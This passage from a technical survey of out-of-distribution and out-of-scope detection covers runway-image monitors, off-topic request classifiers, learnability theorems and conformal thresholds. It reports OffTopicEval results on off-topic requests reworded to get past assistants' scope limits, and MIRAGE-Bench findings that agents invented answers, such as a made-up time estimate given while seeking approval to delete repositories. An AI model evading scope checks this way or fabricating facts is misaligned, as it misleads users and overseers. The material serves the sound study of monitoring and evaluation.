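| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors caught by image statistics | Errors caught by internal features | Correct results rejected by image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
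| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| Strong defocus | 61.6% | 61.6% | 13.0% | 38.4% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |

The simple image statistics rejected every image with strong noise or defocus. They also rejected about 95% of the foggy images, most of which the network got right, and missed most of the errors caused by frosted blur. The monitor of internal features, which had done best on ordinary images, caught few errors in any of these four conditions. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network they supervise, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb them too. They judge that the monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

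### Out-of-scope requests in text

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for assistants with a fixed list of functions. Now known as CLINC150, it covers 150 kinds of request, such as transferring money or updating a to-do list, with 100 training examples of each. It also has 1,200 requests that match none of the 150, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Paid workers wrote both kinds, so writing style does little to distinguish them. Even the workers found the boundary hard to keep in mind, and only about 69% of the requests they meant to be out of scope actually were.

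The table gives results for BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the data:

| Method | Valid requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate detector, 250 examples and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

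The highest catch rate for any system was 66.0%. Wikipedia sentences had worked well as training outliers for a newsgroup classifier but helped little here, probably because they don't look like requests to an assistant, so a detector can reject them by style alone.

A stricter confidence threshold would have caught more out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score across all categories. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation requests were out of scope, so this choice favoured accepting in-scope requests. The results are also old, although researchers still use the dataset. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether methods for grouping texts can leave out texts that belong to no group.

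A detector for CLINC150 learns one fixed list of functions. Chua and colleagues instead trained a classifier that takes a developer's instructions and a user's request and predicts whether the request fits the instructions, so it can work for assistants with different scopes. Developers need such a detector before they have any users, so the team used GPT-4o to generate the training data, over two million pairs of instructions and requests. The experiments used part of this data.

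They built two versions. One processes both texts together, and the other turns each into vectors before comparing them. The table gives the share of off-topic requests that each caught:

| Test | Texts processed together | Texts processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic requests | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Localised harmful requests | 74% | 86% |

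The last three rows use harmful requests from other collections, each paired with a randomly chosen assistant's instructions. The version that did better on synthetic data did worse on all three, so an engineer relying on the synthetic test might have picked the wrong one. But these collections contain few harmless requests, so they don't show how often either version would reject a valid one. Chua and colleagues warn that real requests may differ from synthetic ones, and that "off-topic" means little for an assistant with a very open purpose.

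### Requests reworded to look relevant

A language model can also decide for itself whether a request is in scope. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each assistant had instructions stating what it should and should not answer, and received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. In a harder version, another language model reworded the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's field, without changing what they asked for.

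| Model | Valid requests accepted | Plainly off-topic requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

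The results in the table are for English. Qwen-3 answered about 71% of the reworded requests, though it would seem to have solved the problem from the first two columns alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused nearly all of them, so not all language models share this weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike Qwen-3, refused far more reworded requests than plain ones. Newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

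Many of the failures came from how the models applied their instructions. When Lei and colleagues followed each request with a reminder to go back to the instructions, Llama 3.3 refused 85.4% of the reworded requests, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of the valid ones. But the same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate for valid requests from 96.7% to 56.6%.

Earlier mistakes also affected later decisions. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 normally refused 68.9% of reworded requests, but only 2.8% after it had answered one in the same conversation.

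Reworded off-topic requests are like near-OOD inputs because they share many features with valid ones. In a plot of the models' inputs for one assistant, rewording moved the centre of the off-topic group towards the valid group. But a pickup truck resembles a truck by accident, and the resemblance doesn't grow when a detector improves, whereas someone who rewords a request wants it to pass and can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. An average over a fixed set of requests therefore understates the risk from a persistent user. The rewording in OffTopicEval was a mild test of this risk because the model that reworded the requests never saw the assistants' replies.

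Honest users also ask questions just beyond a system's scope. In *ELOQ* (2025), Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues generated questions that seemed relevant to a news article but couldn't be answered from it. With a basic prompt, 71% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses noted that the article didn't contain the answer. The figure rose to 92% when the prompt included instructions to reason step by step and to say when the answer was missing. Because both instructions were added at once, the gain may owe as much to the second as to the first.

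People may ask an agent questions that it has no information to answer. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent assigned to get a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories. When the colleague asked such a question, the agent invented an estimate of one to two weeks. The 13 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, invented answers to such questions 27% to 50% of the time. Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed with human judges about 76% of the time in a check on 160 samples from the whole benchmark.

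### When out-of-scope requests are rare

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are out of scope. Its detector accepts 95% of the valid requests and 55% of the out-of-scope ones, which is somewhat better than InterNeg's performance on near-OOD photographs.

| | Accepted | Handed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
| Out of scope | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

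Only 450 of the detector's 5,400 alarms (8.3%) are correct. Staff who review them will see about eleven valid requests for every out-of-scope one, and may start approving them without much thought. The detector also misses more than half of the out-of-scope requests.

The same detector looks much better if 10% of requests are out of scope. It then raises 4,500 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones.

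The harm from a false alarm also depends on the system. Larson and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than misses, because an assistant that wrongly rejects a request can ask the user to try again, which is a small annoyance for 4,950 users. A landing system that rejects a quarter of its images may leave the pilot without help when it is needed.

### Does the detector have to generalise too?

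Developers add a scope detector because they can't be sure the system works on inputs outside the range of its tests. A learned detector learns its boundary from examples of valid inputs, and sometimes of outliers too. The most worrying inputs are those nobody foresaw, which are missing from both the detector's examples and its tests. The detector therefore has to extrapolate to judge them, just as the system would to answer them. If this argument is right, a learned detector moves the generalisation problem to another component without solving it.

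Learned detectors catch some out-of-scope inputs much more reliably than others. Chua and colleagues' classifier caught 99% of synthetic off-topic requests but as few as 74% of those from an outside collection. In the landing system, image statistics detected noise perfectly but frosted blur poorly, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the clean training images alone.

Recognizing an input as out of scope is easier than handling it correctly. A pharmacist can see that a prescription is in a foreign language without being able to read it. Similarly, a detector using four crude image statistics rejected every noisy runway image, though the network itself was wrong on most of them. Peng and colleagues found that a small classifier using the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter model detected unanswerable questions about as accurately as a 70-billion-parameter model did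 when asked directly.

The case for learned detectors is strongest for inputs that differ obviously from those the system is meant to handle. To reject an out-of-scope request that has been reworded, a detector has to work out what the user wants, which can be as hard as answering. Detecting the model's own errors can be exactly as hard as the task. If a monitor could flag every mistake of a two-class classifier and nothing else, reversing the flagged answers would give a classifier that is never wrong.

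A developer can set a stricter threshold to miss fewer out-of-scope inputs, but this raises more false alarms. Mistral, for example, refused 76% of reworded requests but also 27% of valid ones. In the example with 100,000 requests, suppose a stricter threshold catches 80% of the out-of-scope requests but accepts only 70% of the valid ones. It would catch 350 more out-of-scope requests than before and raise 24,750 more false alarms. A stricter threshold also doesn't help with an unforeseen input that scores like a typical valid one.

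A more thorough form of caution is to reject everything that lacks positive evidence of being in scope. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, designed a monitor of this kind. It breaks the network's internal activity into 512 features, many of which respond to things like runway edges and markings, and computes the probability that the image is acceptable as

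1 / (1 + exp(−(b + the sum of the weights of the active features))).

The constant b can't be positive and the weights can't be negative, so an image with no active features gets a probability of at most 50%, and each active feature can only raise it. With b = −3 and weights of 2, for example, the probability is 5% with no active features, 73% with two and 95% with three.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 96% using only 34 features. But its test was easy, because the unacceptable images were crops with all four corners of the runway outside the frame, and the monitor had been trained on other crops of the same kind. Valentin and colleagues call an image out-of-model-scope when the necessary features are missing, even if the network's answer is right. An unforeseen scene with straight edges and painted markings could still have those features, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict.

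**Fixed rules and input restrictions need no learning.** An approach from 6 degrees breaks a 4-degree limit whatever the scene looks like, and an engineer can verify the rule before the first flight. Dario and colleagues point out that this allows such monitors to be certified. Where fixed rules apply, they are the best answer to the argument, because an unforeseen position is no harder to check than a familiar one.

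But rules can only cover what the system measures. The landing system's conditions also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset didn't record weather or lighting, so the researchers couldn't write rules for them. The position rules also couldn't detect a corrupted image if the aircraft was in the right place. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't specify the full range of situations in advance.

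Restricting the input avoids some of the difficulty of detecting out-of-scope inputs. A form can reject a laboratory value in the wrong unit, and an assistant that offers a menu of 150 functions can't receive an off-topic question. But a menu doesn't help customers who don't know which function to choose, and helping them is usually why the company wanted an assistant that understands ordinary language.

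## What can be guaranteed about inputs nobody foresaw?

Suppose a wildlife camera's detector registers only whether an animal is brown or grey. Half the animals in its training data are brown and half are grey. Later a new species arrives, whose members might all be brown or all be grey. The training data are the same in either case, so training produces the same detector.

If the detector ranks brown animals as more unusual and the newcomers are brown, each newcomer ranks above the familiar grey animals and ties with the familiar brown ones. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 75%. If the newcomers are grey, the AUROC is 25%. Ranking grey as more unusual swaps the two figures, and ranking the colours equally gives 50% in both cases. The average over the two cases is always 50%, regardless of the number of training photographs.

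Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Learning theorists have tried to work out which assumptions are enough for a guarantee.

### What "learnable" means

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain as a pair of distributions, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs. The analysis fixes a set of possible domains and a set of detectors that training could produce. The training algorithm receives ID examples from one domain but isn't told which. OOD detection is learnable if, given enough examples, the algorithm produces a detector that performs as closely as desired to the best one in the set, whichever domain the examples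 come from.

Let α be the share of later inputs that are OOD. A detector h then has the error rate

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is its error rate on ID inputs and R_out is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. If the algorithm produces the detector hₙ from n examples, learnability requires that

average of R(hₙ) − (lowest R of any available detector) ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set and every α, with an ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. The average is over random training sets. The requirement covers every α because ID examples give no information about how common OOD inputs will be.

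Fang and colleagues show that learning is impossible unless, in every domain and for every α below 1,

lowest R = (1 − α) · (lowest R_in) + α · (lowest R_out).

In other words, a single detector must come as close as possible to both the best result on ID inputs and the best result on OOD inputs. The camera fails this condition. Accepting every animal makes R_in zero and rejecting every animal makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But if the newcomers are brown and make up half of the later animals, even the best detector, which rejects all brown animals, is wrong 25% of the time. If newcomers make up less than a third of the later animals, accepting everything is better, but the training data doesn't show which case applies.

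A similar condition for AUROC is that the best AUROC against a mixture of two kinds of OOD input must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each kind. The camera example fails this condition because the camera can reach 75% against brown newcomers and 75% against grey ones, but only 50% against an even mixture, which looks exactly like the familiar animals.

### When learning is impossible

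The camera struggles with overlap, where an unfamiliar animal looks identical to a familiar one. Fang and colleagues proved that if every domain is possible, including those with overlap, OOD detection is not learnable for any set of at least two detectors that differ in what they reject. When all ID inputs belong to one class and the detector applies a threshold to softmax confidence or the energy score, a single domain with overlap makes learning impossible. Some near-OOD tasks may have such an overlap, and Fang and colleagues did not determine when near-OOD detection is feasible.

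Learning to detect OOD inputs can fail even when they never overlap with ID inputs. The *VC dimension* of a set of detectors is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary two-class learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a large enough training set will lead to a nearly optimal classifier. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, but this does not guarantee that they can learn OOD detection. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can fail without overlap if there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept and at least one detector rejects each input. The possible domains are then too varied for the available detectors.

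Small errors in an estimated density can also make a detector fail, even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that such errors explain why generative models assign high likelihoods to some OOD images.

### When learning is possible

When ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, OOD detection is learnable for some sufficiently large fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. A rule that accepts only exact copies of training examples would eventually succeed, because it would never accept an OOD image and, with enough examples, would accept nearly every ID image. However, no real training set could be nearly large enough.

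Restricting the domains gives more useful guarantees. Fang and colleagues studied a case with bounded inputs and only finitely many possible ID distributions. In that case, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly the best both on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The camera does not meet this condition because no single ranking or threshold suits both brown and grey newcomers.

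They also found that learning is possible when every region of the input space has at least a minimum density of ID or OOD inputs, provided that the set of detectors includes a perfect one and isn't too complex. A region with no training examples is then probably an OOD region. For far-OOD inputs, learning is possible if they lie at least some fixed distance from all ID inputs and the input space is bounded. Under these assumptions, even nearest-neighbour detection eventually succeeds.

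### A gap that training data cannot reveal

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), makes the limits of non-overlap more concrete. Suppose valid sensor readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, except perhaps for one tiny gap. If there is a gap, every OOD reading is the same number inside it. Even without a gap, 1,000 training readings have a 99% chance of missing any particular stretch of width 0.00001. The detector therefore can't distinguish a real gap from a stretch where no reading happened to fall.

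A detector could guard against the gap by rejecting every stretch that contains no training reading. The range contains 100,000 stretches of this width, and 1,000 readings fall in at most 1,000 of them, so this detector would reject at least 99% of the range. More data would not help, because the gap could be even narrower. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) over all domains without overlap. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts every input has an error of 10%.

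The construction also refuted a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work that detection is learnable if the set of detectors is simple enough for ordinary learning and always contains one that does well on both ID and OOD inputs. The set of detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one is simple enough, with a VC dimension of 1, and includes a perfect detector for each of these domains, but no algorithm can reliably find it.

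### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Fang and colleagues require the same ε(n) for all domains, so an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri call this *uniform* learnability. They add a weaker, *non-uniform* version, in which the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy in every domain, but the number of examples may depend on the domain and have no upper limit. The table shows what is possible under different assumptions:

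| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| At least a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
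| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

The weaker definition reverses the negative results for far-OOD inputs in an unlimited space, for gradually changing densities, and for convex regions with a density. It does not help when the only assumption is no overlap.

Far-OOD inputs all lie more than τ from the ID data, so an algorithm that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an OOD input. Its only errors are false alarms, and it can collect ID data until these become rare. Detection also works, for a similar reason, when the OOD density is zero at every ID input and can't rise quickly, because few OOD inputs can then lie close to the ID data. This second result doesn't require a fixed distance between ID and OOD inputs, so it covers some near-OOD problems.

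The number of examples can be enormous. For inputs with n features, an ID region at most R across and a separation of τ, the proof divides the space around the ID data into M small cubes, with

M < (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ.

It then shows that (M/ε) · log(M/ε) examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose R is ten times τ and ε is 5%. With two features, M is at most 800, so about 155,000 examples are enough. With ten features, the formula gives about 10²¹ examples, and with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the upper limit for M has over 9,000 digits. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so real data may need far fewer examples, especially if the data occupy only a small part of the space.

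### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a detector with a guarantee against every possible OOD distribution, but they allow good performance on restricted kinds of OOD input, which is what benchmarks measure. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a worst-case analysis lets an adversary choose the domain, whereas nobody chooses benchmark images to defeat a particular detector. Their results still don't explain in general why detectors succeed in practice, and they suggest that an average-case analysis might explain more of that success. The worst case is more relevant when a user keeps rewording a forbidden request until it passes.

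Assumptions about the OOD inputs also need justification. The far-OOD detector requires a value of τ in advance, but we cannot infer from ID examples how far away the OOD inputs will be. An engineer might justify a value of τ for a known hazard by testing examples of it, but those tests would not justify the same value for an unknown hazard.

Some guarantees rest instead on assumptions about the ID data, such as the assumption in Morteza and Li's proof that the data form bell-shaped clouds. On real networks, their score showed no visible advantage over the Mahalanobis distance, which has no such guarantee. Both scores had an average AUROC of 93.2% for CIFAR-10 and 82.7% for CIFAR-100 over six OOD test sets. The energy score, which also lacks the guarantee, had a better FPR95 than either on CIFAR-10.

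### What a threshold can promise

It is much easier to guarantee a limit on false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input's score with the scores of n ID inputs that the detector did not train on. If a low score means "unusual", the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs with an equal or lower score) / (n + 1).

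If an engineer holds out 999 inputs and 12 of them score no higher than a new input, the new input's p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%. A detector that flags every input with a p-value of at most 5% flags a new input when at most 49 held-out inputs score no higher than it.

The guarantee depends on the new ID input being *exchangeable* with the 999 held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. If no scores tie, the new input is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it if it ranks among the lowest 50, so the chance of a false alarm is exactly 5%. This holds for any scoring method and any ID distribution, but it can fail if the ID inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner.

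The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets, and the false alarm rate for an engineer's one set may be higher or lower. With 999 held-out inputs, the rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution and falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. With 99, its standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues give corrections that guard against an unlucky held-out set, but these make inputs harder to flag. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% confidence, one correction raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

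The 5% guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit the number of missed OOD inputs. A detector that assigns random scores has the same guarantee but would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. A detector that consistently scores OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones, as some generative models do with images of house numbers, could meet the guarantee and catch none of them.

The same argument does work in reverse for a known kind of OOD input. With 999 foggy images, an engineer can set the threshold so that the detector wrongly accepts at most 5% of new foggy images from the same source. This guarantee doesn't cover snowy images, and the threshold might also reject many clear ones.

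Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the share of alarms that are false, which can be very large when OOD inputs are rare. Given m new inputs and a limit q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which at least k inputs have p-values no greater than kq/m, and flags those inputs. On average, the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms is at most q, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. With 999 held-out inputs, no p-value can be below 0.1%, so with 1,000 new inputs and a q of 10%, the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. A single OOD input would therefore almost always go unflagged, however strange it looked.

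### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

Limiting false alarms to 5% may not give the best balance between false alarms and misses. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how much it helps to know the kind of threat in advance. Like Guérin and colleagues, they designed their monitors to detect a network's wrong answers and paired each of three image datasets with nine threats, from new classes to adversarial attacks. They used two networks and four scores per dataset, for a total of 24 monitors.

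They left the scores unchanged and chose each threshold using one of four sets of data:

- ID images only;
- ID images and examples of the threat in the test;
- ID images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ID images and examples of all nine threats.

Results were best when the threat was known. Adding examples of the actual threat to examples of the other eight made no significant difference, apparently because the other examples diluted its effect. Using examples of the other eight alone was no substitute for knowing the threat. The researchers recommend using only in-distribution images when the threat is unknown, and choosing the threshold that maximises the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted.

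One example shows how the threshold can go wrong. The monitor used the Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 network, and the threat was an attack that shifts every pixel slightly. The AUROC was 84.8% in every case because the scores were the same:

| Data used to choose the threshold | Errors caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ID images only | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| ID images and this attack | 87.9% | 71.3% |
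| ID images and the eight other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% |

Here, knowing the attack improved the balance only slightly, but using the wrong threats made the monitor miss many more errors. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the other threats. Some barely changed an image but caused an error, while others changed it a lot without affecting the answer, so the scores of both right and wrong answers spread out. Training on varied outliers can improve a detector's scores, but this experiment suggests that varied threats are a poor guide for setting the threshold.

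The main comparison ranks the four approaches over 216 combinations of monitor and threat, so it shows which approach tends to perform best but not by how much. It also casts doubt on tests that choose a threshold using examples of the same threat they then evaluate performance against. An engineer who had such examples would normally have trained the network on them, and nobody has examples of an unforeseen threat.
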